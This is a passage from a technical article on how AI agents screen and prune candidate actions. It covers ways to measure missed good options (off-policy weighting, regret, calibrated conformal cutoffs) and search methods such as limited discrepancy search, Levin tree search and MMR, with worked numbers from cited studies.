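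Mixing the two designs protects against this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates the error rates of models that rarely fail. It samples more heavily from inputs on which a model tends to fail, but mixes in the original distribution so that no weight becomes too large. If the evaluator here used half of the 300 checks on a random sample of all 10,000 options, each option would have at least a 1.5% chance of being checked, and no weight would exceed 67.

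### When an option had no chance

Researchers also use inverse-probability weighting for *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating from an old policy's logs how well a new policy would have done. They multiply each logged reward by the new policy's probability of taking the logged action, divide by the old policy's probability of taking it, and average the results.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims explain in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that this estimate is right on average only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. An action the old policy could never take doesn't appear in the log, so the formula counts its reward as zero, and weighting can't correct this because there is no observation to weight.

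A fixed top-k screen is an extreme case, since it always gives the same shortlist for the same request. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the old system always shows three items in the same order, and the new one would show that order only 10% of the time. If every order earned a reward of 1, the estimate of the new system's average reward from the old system's logs would be 0.1 instead of 1.

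When rewards are negative, counting unlogged actions as zero can make a bad policy look good. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes unlogged actions 60% of the time, and each has a reward of −1. Counting those rewards as zero raises the bad policy's estimated average by 0.6 to −0.1, the same as the good policy's. Collecting more data with the old system would not correct this.

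Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to learn from such logs: forbidding the unlogged actions, predicting their rewards with a model, and considering only policies that rarely take those actions. They found the third particularly effective. But all three either avoid the unlogged actions or guess their rewards, so an evaluator can't use them to find out what the screen missed.

Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness in what people click to estimate how a different order of items would do. This can work even if the order on a page never changes, because different users still click different items. It can't be used to estimate the value of an item the system never displayed, since nobody could have clicked it.

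Before collecting the logs, the evaluator has to give rejected options some chance of reaching the shortlist. For example, the agent could add one randomly chosen rejected option to its shortlist in 1% of decisions and record the probability of each addition. To learn what the option was worth, the evaluator must then have the agent run it, preferably in a simulation or a disposable copy of the system if it might do harm.

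### Estimating how rarely an agent proposes an action

If a good action is missing from the candidate set, the evaluator may want to know whether this was bad luck or whether the agent would almost never propose it. Many different texts can usually express the same action, so the evaluator has to estimate its prior by sampling instead of calculating it directly. Ordinary sampling is impractical for an action with a prior of one in a million.

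Researchers who study rare harmful outputs have developed methods for this problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. It splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if an output must pass six levels, and a tenth of the outputs that reach each level pass it, the event has a probability of one in a million. The evaluator only has to estimate six probabilities of about 10%.

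Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by sampling from the original model and periodically shifting the sampling budget toward unfinished outputs that seem more likely to lead to the event. They judge this likelihood from the model's internal representations, so they don't have to train a second model to guide the sampling. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, this method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. However, if one route to the event doesn't show up in the internal signals they use, few samples will follow that route, and the estimate may often be too low.

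*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. It uses 1,000 queries to measure how the chance of a harmful output rises from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, then extends the trend to the top 0.001%, the level that matters for 100,000 queries. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries. These methods were developed for harmful outputs, so it is unclear how well they would work for an agent's useful but unlikely actions.

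### Counting what a miss costs

Ordinary recall counts every decision equally, whatever its stakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that keeping the best option is worth one point in each of 99 decisions and 1,000 points in another. A screen that drops the best option only in the 1,000-point decision has a recall of 99%, but it preserves only 99 of the 1,099 points, or 9%.

*Value-weighted recall* reflects this difference. It is

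(total value of the best options kept) / (total value of the best options in all decisions)

However, value-weighted recall counts a miss as a total loss even if a good substitute survives. If an option worth 990 remained on the shortlist in the large decision, the measure would still be 9%, although the agent could get almost all the available value.

*Regret* takes substitutes into account. It is the value of the best option minus the value of the option the agent chose, and the evaluator can split it among the stages of a decision. Suppose the best possible action is worth 100, the best in the candidate set 90, the best on the shortlist 60, and the chosen one 55. The total regret is 45, of which 10 comes from generation, 30 from the screen and 5 from the final choice. A better screen could recover at most 30 of those points.

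Both measures depend heavily on rare, high-stakes decisions, which a random test may not contain. If one decision in 100 is high-stakes, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none. The evaluator should therefore sample high-stakes decisions more often and use inverse-probability weights to calculate the overall averages. To do this, the evaluator must recognize these decisions before seeing how the agent did, from signs such as the amount of money involved or whether the action can be undone.

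### Faults in the answer key

A screen can look worse than it is if the answer key leaves out acceptable options. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a tool-retrieval test with 7,360 requests, each with a single accepted set of tools. One request is for historical events on a calendar date. The key accepts only one tool, although at least four others do the same job.

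A language model first split each request into parts, and a retriever found 20 candidate tools for each part. To find equivalents of the accepted tool, a second model compared its documentation with that of the candidates. A third model then checked whether the tools in each combination would work together. This process found at least one equivalent tool for 67.9% of the parts and an average of 5.3 acceptable combinations per request.

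For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, one of the retrievers tested, the wider key raised completeness at 10 from 30.4% to 35.5% on web tools and from 69.2% to 72.5% on code tools. The narrow key therefore explains some of the retriever's apparent misses, but far from all.

The narrow answer key had also made training retrievers for tool search look more useful than it was. Once equivalent tools counted as right, a small trained retriever's lead over its untrained version shrank from 6.4 points to 4.5 on the usual ranking score, which gives more credit for placing right tools near the top. A larger one's lead shrank from 7.2 to 3.8. The untrained versions had lost more credit than the trained ones when equivalent tools were marked wrong.

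The wider key may have faults of its own. Accepting more answers can only raise a score, so the increase doesn't prove that the new answers are right. Qwen3-Embedding-4B also retrieved the proposed equivalents, so the key still lacks any that it missed. The key may favor that retriever and others like it. In one of the three tool categories, the Qwen3 retrievers gained 8.9 to 10.1 points on average across the measures, compared with 3.5 to 6.7 for the others.

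How much this matters depends on the catalog. In Zhang's AppWorld test, the labels list an alternative source for only 48 of 3,801 inputs. Accepting these alternatives would have removed at most six functions from each retrieval method's count of misses, so the strict key had little effect on the results.

The choice of test cases can also distort the results. Suppose two scorers each lose the best option in 10% of decisions, independently. If an evaluator collects 100 decisions where the first scorer failed and tests both on them, the first fails on all 100 and the second on about ten, so the second looks far better although they are equally good. A collection of known failures is useful for studying their causes, but not for estimating how common they are or comparing scorers. Choosing the decisions before seeing any scores, as in Qian and colleagues' travelling-salesman study, avoids this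 problem.

### A protocol for an evaluator

1. Before looking at any scores, define what makes an option good and how to value it. Choose the test decisions by a fixed rule, include extra high-stakes ones, and record each decision's chance of selection.
2. Run the agent and save every candidate set, score and shortlist.
3. On problems small enough to solve exactly, compare the shortlist with the best options. Keep the same share of options as the real screen does.
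4. Ask a stronger model or a human expert for other options, and check whether the agent generated them.
5. Fully evaluate a sample of the rejected options. Draw half of it at random from all of them and half from those most likely to be good, and weight the results. If the random half finds nothing, report the 3/n bound, where n is the number of options in that half.
6. Evaluate the apparent misses again with fresh rollouts or by running the actions. Add any acceptable alternatives to the answer key and recalculate the scores.
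7. Run the agent again on the same tasks with the missed options added to its shortlist, and count the tasks whose outcome changes in each direction.
8. Report recall, value-weighted recall and the regret from each stage, with their margins of error, and list the largest individual losses separately.

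## How can an agent miss less without evaluating everything?

An agent can miss fewer good options with the same number of evaluations if it doesn't delete every option with a low score. It can delete an option only when the gap in scores is large, return later to options it passed over, or reserve a few evaluations for options with low scores. None of these helps when the candidate set contains no good action, so the agent may also need a way to get better candidates.

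### Setting the cutoff from past searches

A rule that keeps the top four candidates ignores how close the fifth one came. PAC-CF, the method of Qian and colleagues, deletes a candidate only if it trails the highest score by more than a set number of points. It takes that number from past tasks, using *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods that turn past errors into a margin with a known failure rate. The procedure has six steps:

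1. Run the original search on tasks set aside for this purpose, with the new filter switched off. Record every set of candidates and their scores, each the average of four ratings.
2. After the search ends, use a verifier to find out which candidates could have led to a solution.
3. At each decision with at least one such valid candidate, subtract the best valid candidate's score from the highest score.
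4. Keep only the largest of these gaps for each task, because one bad deletion can lose the whole plan.
5. Sort the gaps from 60 tasks and use the 58th smallest as the threshold.
6. On new tasks, delete only candidates that trail the leader by more than the threshold, and let the search continue as before.

If a new task is of the same kind as the 60 old ones, its largest gap is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined order. The new gap therefore has at least a 58/61 (95.1%) chance of being no larger than the 58th old gap, which is why the 58th was chosen. When the new gap is no larger, at least one valid candidate survives at every decision where the original search had one.

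This procedure doesn't need to estimate L, the bound on the scorer's bias that made the earlier theorem hard to apply. A poor scorer produces large gaps and a loose threshold. For Game24, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the scorer, the thresholds ranged from 20 to 50 points out of 100, depending on the search program. They ranged from 45 to 85 with Ministral-3-14B, which ranked cities no better than chance in the travelling-salesman study.

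In the first section's puzzle, the only listed step that leads to 24 trailed by six points, so all of these thresholds would have kept it, along with both dead ends. Safe thresholds tend to remove few candidates. In four of the search programs, the Game24 thresholds for the first scorer would have removed between 4.6% and 13.3% of the candidates in the original searches.

### What the calibrated cutoff saved

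Qian and colleagues tested the filter with five search programs on Game24, Blocksworld (a block-stacking planning test) and GTA (a test of planning tool calls). They compared each program with and without the filter under four limits on model requests per task. In the table, "Results" means the success rate for Game24 and Blocksworld and an average accuracy score for GTA.

| Request limit | Change in results, in points (95% interval) | Requests saved | Tokens saved |
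|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.09 (0.25 to 1.94) | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| 200 | +0.81 (0.04 to 1.59) | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| 300 | +0.37 (−0.42 to 1.15) | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| 500 | +0.19 (−0.63 to 1.03) | 9.8% | 10.9% |

The savings columns cover only tasks that both versions finished within the limit. Across all tasks, the filter saved 6.1% to 9.5% of requests.

At 300 and 500 requests, the interval for the change in results includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter helped or harmed. The average also combines gains and losses. Much of the gain came from ToolTree, which normally keeps a fixed number of top candidates. When the filter replaced that rule, ToolTree's average result rose by 4.4 points at every request limit. Excluding ToolTree, the average change fell from +0.3 points at 100 requests to −0.9 at 500. On Game24, the filter lowered success by 1.6 points at 300 requests and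 1.8 at 500, and both intervals are entirely below zero.

A plausible explanation for this pattern is that when the search has few requests, deleting some branches lets it use those requests on better ones. A search with many requests would have reached the better branches anyway, so deletion helps less and can still remove a solution.

A calibrated cutoff is not always looser than the one it replaces. ToolTree's threshold on Blocksworld was zero, which means a valid candidate had the highest score at every recorded decision in at least 58 of the 60 calibration tasks. The filter kept only the top scorer and any candidates tied with it, and success rose by 9 points. On Game24, ToolTree's success fell by 3 points, but it made 47% fewer requests.

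### Where the guarantee stops

The 95% figure applies only to the path that the original search takes. Once the filter deletes a candidate, the search uses its remaining requests elsewhere and reaches decisions that calibration did not cover, where a valid candidate may trail by more. In two tests, the filter still kept a valid candidate from start to finish in 97.5% of the relevant Game24 runs (see the previous section) and in 494 of 495 Blocksworld runs, but the theorem does not guarantee such results on the new paths.

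Calibration gives the least protection against rare misses. Suppose a kind of action that the scorer badly underrates is decisive in one task out of 100. Then there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 calibration tasks contains it. Even if one or two do, they may not affect the threshold, which leaves out the two largest gaps by design. Sixty tasks can support a guarantee of at most 60/61, or 98.4%. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 tasks, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999.

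The result can also depend heavily on the target. When Qian and colleagues lowered the target from 95% to 90%, the threshold moved from the 58th gap to the 55th. This lowered the threshold from 90 points to 15 for one search program on Blocksworld with Ministral as the scorer. At 500 requests, average success on Blocksworld was 0.4 points below that of the unfiltered searches with the 95% target and 7.8 points below with the 90% target.

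A developer has to repeat the calibration after changing the scorer, the search program or the type of task. The verifier may also take a lot of time or compute, since few real tasks allow an exact check as Game24 does.

The same arithmetic could set the length of a list of retrieved tools. For each of 60 labelled requests, the developer would record the rank of the lowest-ranked tool that the request needs. If the 58th-best of these ranks were 40, a list of 40 tools would include every tool needed for at least 95% of similar requests.

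### Returning to rejected options

An agent that can go back to an earlier decision has less need to discard options. It can put unpromising ones at the end of the queue and try them if the better-looking ones fail.

*Limited discrepancy search*, which William Harvey and Matthew Ginsberg proposed in 1995, suits a scorer that is usually right but makes a few mistakes in a long plan. The program first takes the scorer's top choice at every step. If that route fails, it tries the routes that depart from the top choice at one step (one "discrepancy"), then at two steps, and so on.

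Take a plan of three steps with two options at each, where A is the scorer's choice and B is the other:

| Departures | Routes |
|---|---|
| 0 | AAA |
| 1 | BAA, ABA, AAB |
| 2 | BBA, BAB, ABB |
| 3 | BBB |

Suppose the scorer was wrong about the first step and right about the rest, so only BAA works. Depth-first search tries every route that begins with its first choice before it reconsiders that choice, so it would try four routes starting with A and find BAA fifth. Limited discrepancy search finds it second. The advantage grows with the length of the plan. With 20 such steps, depth-first search could try 524,288 routes before it reconsidered the first step.

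An earlier section calculated that a screen which is right 95% of the time at each step keeps a 20-step plan intact only 36% of the time. With two options per step and independent errors, a few departures recover most of the lost plans:

| Most departures allowed | Different routes | Chance that they include the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36% |
| 1 | 21 | 74% |
| 2 | 211 | 92% |
| 3 | 1,351 | 98% |

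With five options per step, allowing just two departures gives 3,121 routes. The method also loses its advantage when the scorer's errors share a cause. If the plan needs six actions of a kind that the scorer always ranks second, the program has to allow up to six departures, which gives 60,460 routes even with two options per step.

*Levin tree search*, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues described in 2018, uses the policy's probabilities instead of its ranking. The probability of a position is the product of the priors of the actions leading to it. At every turn, the program expands the position with the lowest value of

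depth / probability

where depth is the number of actions taken so far. Long and unlikely routes wait, but the program never discards them. Apart from the starting position, it expands at most d/π positions before it reaches a solution of depth d and probability π.

The proof uses the ratio of depth to probability, which only increases along a route because depth rises and probability falls. The program therefore reaches the solution before it expands any position with a ratio above d/π. This means the last position on each route explored so far has a depth of at most d/π times its probability. The probabilities of these end points add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most d/π. Every explored position lies on one of these routes, so there are at most d/π explored positions.

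Suppose a solution has ten steps, nine with a prior of 90% and one with a prior of 1%. The solution's probability is the product of these, about 0.39%, so the program finds it within about 2,600 expansions. If a screen dropped the unlikely step, the program would never find the solution. With two unlikely steps, the bound rises to about 230,000 expansions. With one unlikely step, drawing complete ten-step runs from the policy would also take about 2,600 steps on average, but there would be a 37% chance of not finding the solution within that many steps.

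The bound doesn't help if the policy gives a needed action zero probability. If the program can list its options, the designer can spread 1% of the probability evenly over all of them. With 100 options, each then has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. This shrinks the policy's own probabilities by 1%, which raises the bound for a ten-step solution by at most 11%.

Which of the two searches is better depends on how the policy goes wrong. If it ranks the right opening step second but gives it a prior of only 1 in 10,000, limited discrepancy search tries that step almost at once, while Levin tree search may take a very long time. Progressive widening in Go, described earlier, relies on ranks because they can be useful even when the probabilities are badly wrong. If the right step ranks 30th with a prior of 1%, Levin tree search is the better choice because it uses the probabilities.

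Both searches must be able to return to earlier positions and recognize a solution. That is easy in a puzzle or a disposable copy of a computer, but an agent cannot undo an email it has sent.

Combining this kind of search with deletion can undo its main benefit. Levin tree search was one of the five programs in Qian and colleagues' tests, and the filter deleted candidates before the search ordered them, which left the deleted branches with no bound. On Game24 with 100 requests, this program had 3 fewer successes in 100 with the filter, and the filter saved practically no requests on the tasks that both versions finished. On Blocksworld, the program gained 3 points with the filter, so the combination can still help when the scorer is good.

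### Reserving a few evaluations

Suppose an agent has 100 options and can fully evaluate ten. *Reserved exploration* takes the eight with the highest scores and draws two at random from the other 92, instead of taking the top ten.

If the scorer ranks one excellent option near the bottom every time, the top-ten rule never finds it. The two random places find it in 2/92, or 2.2%, of decisions. Over 50 similar decisions, the chance of finding it at least once is

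1 − (1 − 2/92)^50 = 67%

An agent that evaluates the top eight options by score and two random others will usually skip the options ranked ninth and tenth. In the bell-curve model from the second section, with a correlation of 0.8 between score and value, an agent that picks the ten highest-scoring of 100 options evaluates the best one 88% of the time. With the top eight and two random others, that falls to 84%. The agent accepts a slightly higher chance of missing the best option through ordinary scoring errors in exchange for some protection against a blind spot in the score.

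Whether reserved exploration is worthwhile depends mainly on whether the agent remembers the option it finds. If the agent forgets it, the option is available in about one of the 50 decisions on average, compared with about 20 if the agent remembers it and considers it from then on. An agent that starts each task without a record of earlier ones therefore gains little from reserved exploration, unless a developer reads the logs and corrects the scorer.

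One evaluation also has to be enough to show how good the option is, because repeat tries come slowly at a 2.2% chance per decision. The wait grows with the number of options. With 10,000 tools instead of 100, the two random places would take about 5,000 decisions on average to reach a given tool.

If evaluating a random option means running it, the agent needs a disposable copy of the system or must limit its random picks to actions it can undo. A game program doesn't have this constraint, which is one reason MuZero can add noise to its search with little downside.

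### Guesses that cannot remove an option

A fast model can also save time without screening options. In *speculative execution*, it predicts the agent's next step, and the system starts that step early. The main model still decides what to do. If the prediction was right, the result is ready, and if not, the system discards the early work.

*Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic forms of speculation. The fast model can predict the next action while the main model is still choosing it, so the system can run the action early. It can also predict what the environment will return, so the main model can start reasoning before the real result arrives. A third form chains the two.

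In the first form, a correct guess saves either the time the action takes or the time between the fast model finishing and the main model finishing, whichever is shorter. If the main model needs 5 seconds, the fast one 2 seconds and the action 4 seconds, a correct guess saves 3 of the 9 seconds that the main model and the action would take in sequence.

A wrong guess must not change anything, so the system runs an action early only if it is on a fixed list of read-only actions, such as looking up an order. The guess must also match the agent's actual choice exactly, including every argument. These conditions keep hit rates low. On six sets of tasks, a fast model without memory guessed right 12.5% to 20.5% of the time. With records of past tasks, the best version for each set reached 17.4% to 40.0%.

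The measured savings are modest. In a live test on questions that require several Wikipedia searches, 40% of guesses were right, and the estimated saving was 892 seconds out of 19,024, or about 5%. The main model took about 4.9 seconds per step and the fast model 1.7. In a simulated household, the saving depended on how long the environment took to respond. With delays under 3 seconds, the fast model took 2.7 seconds, which used up most of the available time.

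Wrong guesses also cost money. When the system starts the main model early on a guessed observation, each wrong guess wastes one main-model call. If 40% of guesses are right, that adds an average of 0.6 main-model calls per guess, on top of the cost of making the guess.

Speculative execution has one clear advantage over a screen because the fast model always receives the right answer. A screen that wrongly drops an option gets no feedback about it, as in the train-yard program. Li and colleagues saved the fast model's wrong guesses with what really happened and later showed the model similar cases. In the household simulator, this raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 38.6%.

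The method does not reduce omissions by itself, because the main model considers the same options with or without it. The agent could spend the saved time on more evaluations, but 5% more time adds only half an evaluation to a budget of ten.

### Asking for new candidates

After a generation failure, the agent needs another set of candidates. It can discover this only if something judges the candidates against a fixed standard rather than against each other.

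Some agents make this judgment with a *text world model*, which predicts in words what an action would do. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of such models, distinguishes three ways to use one as a check. It can accept or reject a single action, rank several, or have the agent propose new candidates. WAC, a web agent in the third group, predicts the outcome of each candidate and has a judge give it a confidence rating with reasons. If every rating falls below a threshold, WAC returns the rejected actions and the reasons to the model that proposed them and asks for others. The survey reports that WAC consistently outperformed methods that only ranked their candidates on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images.

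The benefit of asking for a new set depends on how well the judge recognizes a bad one. Suppose 60% of sets contain a good action, and the judge always picks it when it is there. When there is none, the judge accepts a poor action 30% of the time and otherwise asks for a new set. The agent then ends up with a good action in 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 83%, of decisions, and needs an average of 1.4 sets. If the judge accepts a poor action 90% of the time, the agent ends up with a good action in only 62.5% of decisions, compared with 60% if it never asks for a new set.

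This calculation assumes that each new set is an independent draw, but a generator with a blind spot would keep leaving out the same action. Giving it the reasons for rejection can lead it to propose actions it otherwise wouldn't. Repeated tool search works similarly when the agent uses an error message or a tool's definition to decide what to look for next.

Regeneration can also make an agent miss good actions. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that a check that relies on a wrong prediction may reject the correct action. If the world model always mispredicts that action, each rejection also steers the generator toward other actions.

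How often this happens depends on the setting. Fine-tuned world models cited in the survey predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time in structured text environments such as the household simulator, but do much worse on an open-ended shopping site. Models that are only prompted are much less reliable. Another study in the survey found that language models often fail to predict side effects that spread through a company's systems, so this kind of check could also pass an action that does hidden damage.

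### More varied proposals

An agent has little to choose from if its eight candidates all express the same idea. Sampling without replacement prevents exact repeats, but the agent can still propose the same plan in different words.

An agent can miss fewer good actions by drawing candidates from more than one source. Suppose two models each never propose the needed action in 30% of situations, and propose it in half of their draws in the rest. Eight draws from one model miss the action in about 30% of situations. Four draws from each miss it in about 12%, if the two models' blind spots are unrelated. Models that learned from similar data may share blind spots, in which case the second model would add little.

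Another remedy is to reward candidates for differing from those already chosen, as maximin search does. A simple and much older rule, *maximal marginal relevance* (MMR), scores a candidate by

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest item already kept)

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, a candidate with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.03, while one with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.20. The rule prefers the second, which is less relevant but adds something new.

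### What pruning costs a research agent

In *Not Worth Another Token*, Kolukuluru, Ashok and colleagues (2026) tested MMR and other pruning rules in a program that researches a question and writes a report. The program splits the question into smaller ones, searches the web for each, and adds questions based on what it finds. The researchers pruned at up to three points: before a search, right after it, and before the program wrote the report. They ran each version on the same 100 questions. A language model judged the quality of the reports, and a separate score measured how many key points from reference documents each report covered, with a penalty for contradicting them.

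| Pruning | Tokens (thousands) | Minutes | Judged quality | Key-point score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 375 | 57 | 57.8 | 70.2 |
| MMR after each search | 115 | 23 | 56.6 | 63.5 |
| Language model after each search | 212 | 39 | 59.7 | 49.7 |
| MMR before writing | 366 | 74 | 57.8 | 65.3 |
| Novelty rule after each search, coverage rule before writing | 138 | 27 | 59.5 | 44.3 |
| MMR at all three points | 100 | 19 | 55.9 | 63.4 |

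Pruning early saves far more work than pruning just before writing, when the program has already done nearly all its searching. Discarding a finding early also prevents the searches it would have led to, so an early mistake can lose a whole line of inquiry.

Judged quality changed little and sometimes rose, but the key-point score fell in all 37 pruned versions. In the fifth row, the judge rated the pruned reports slightly higher than the unpruned ones, even though they scored 26 points lower on key points. A developer who tracked only judged quality and cost would have chosen this version. A judge that reads only the finished report has trouble noticing what is missing.

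The sizes of these drops are less reliable than their direction. One diversity-based rule scored 43.3 on key points when used after each search, but 62.3 when the program applied it again before writing. The extra pruning could only remove evidence, so the 19-point gain suggests that the score is unstable or depends heavily on how the program writes up what is left. Selecting for varied evidence did not reliably protect coverage, since that rule did worse than MMR when each pruned only after the searches.

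Applying MMR after each search cut the average number of steps from 29 to about 9, but the experiment also lacks a comparison with a search limited to the same budget from the start. Kolukuluru and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important missing control. Without it, we can't tell how much of the result comes from choosing well and how much from the unpruned program doing more work than it needed.

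### Matching the method to the error

| Method | Error it addresses | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated cutoff | Deleting a good option over a small score gap | New tasks resemble the calibration tasks | Labelled past searches and fewer deletions |
| Limited discrepancy search | A few ranking mistakes in a long plan | The agent can go back and recognize a solution | Many more routes for each extra departure |
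| Levin tree search | Skipping steps with low priors | As above, and no needed step has a prior of zero | Up to depth divided by probability |
| Reserved exploration | Blind spots in repeated decisions | The agent learns from a find and can test safely | Evaluations spent on poor options |
| Speculative execution | None; it saves time | Early actions are read-only | Wasted model calls |
| Regeneration | Generation failures | The judge can recognize a bad set | More generating and judging |
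| Varied proposals | Candidate sets full of near-repeats | The sources have different blind spots | Fewer draws of each source's likely actions |
| Early pruning by novelty | None; it saves searches | Similar findings add little | Lost key points |

The regret breakdown from the previous section can show where to start. In its example, screening lost 30 points and generation lost 10, so calibrating the cutoff could recover more than generating options again. If the losses were reversed, loosening the cutoff would mostly add work.

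Most of these methods let more options reach the final choice, so an agent that uses them may also need protection against bad picks, such as a quantilizer. Reserved exploration conflicts with a quantilizer because it deliberately tries unlikely actions, which a quantilizer rarely picks. An agent can use both if it explores only where mistakes are reversible and applies the quantilizer to actions it cannot undo.
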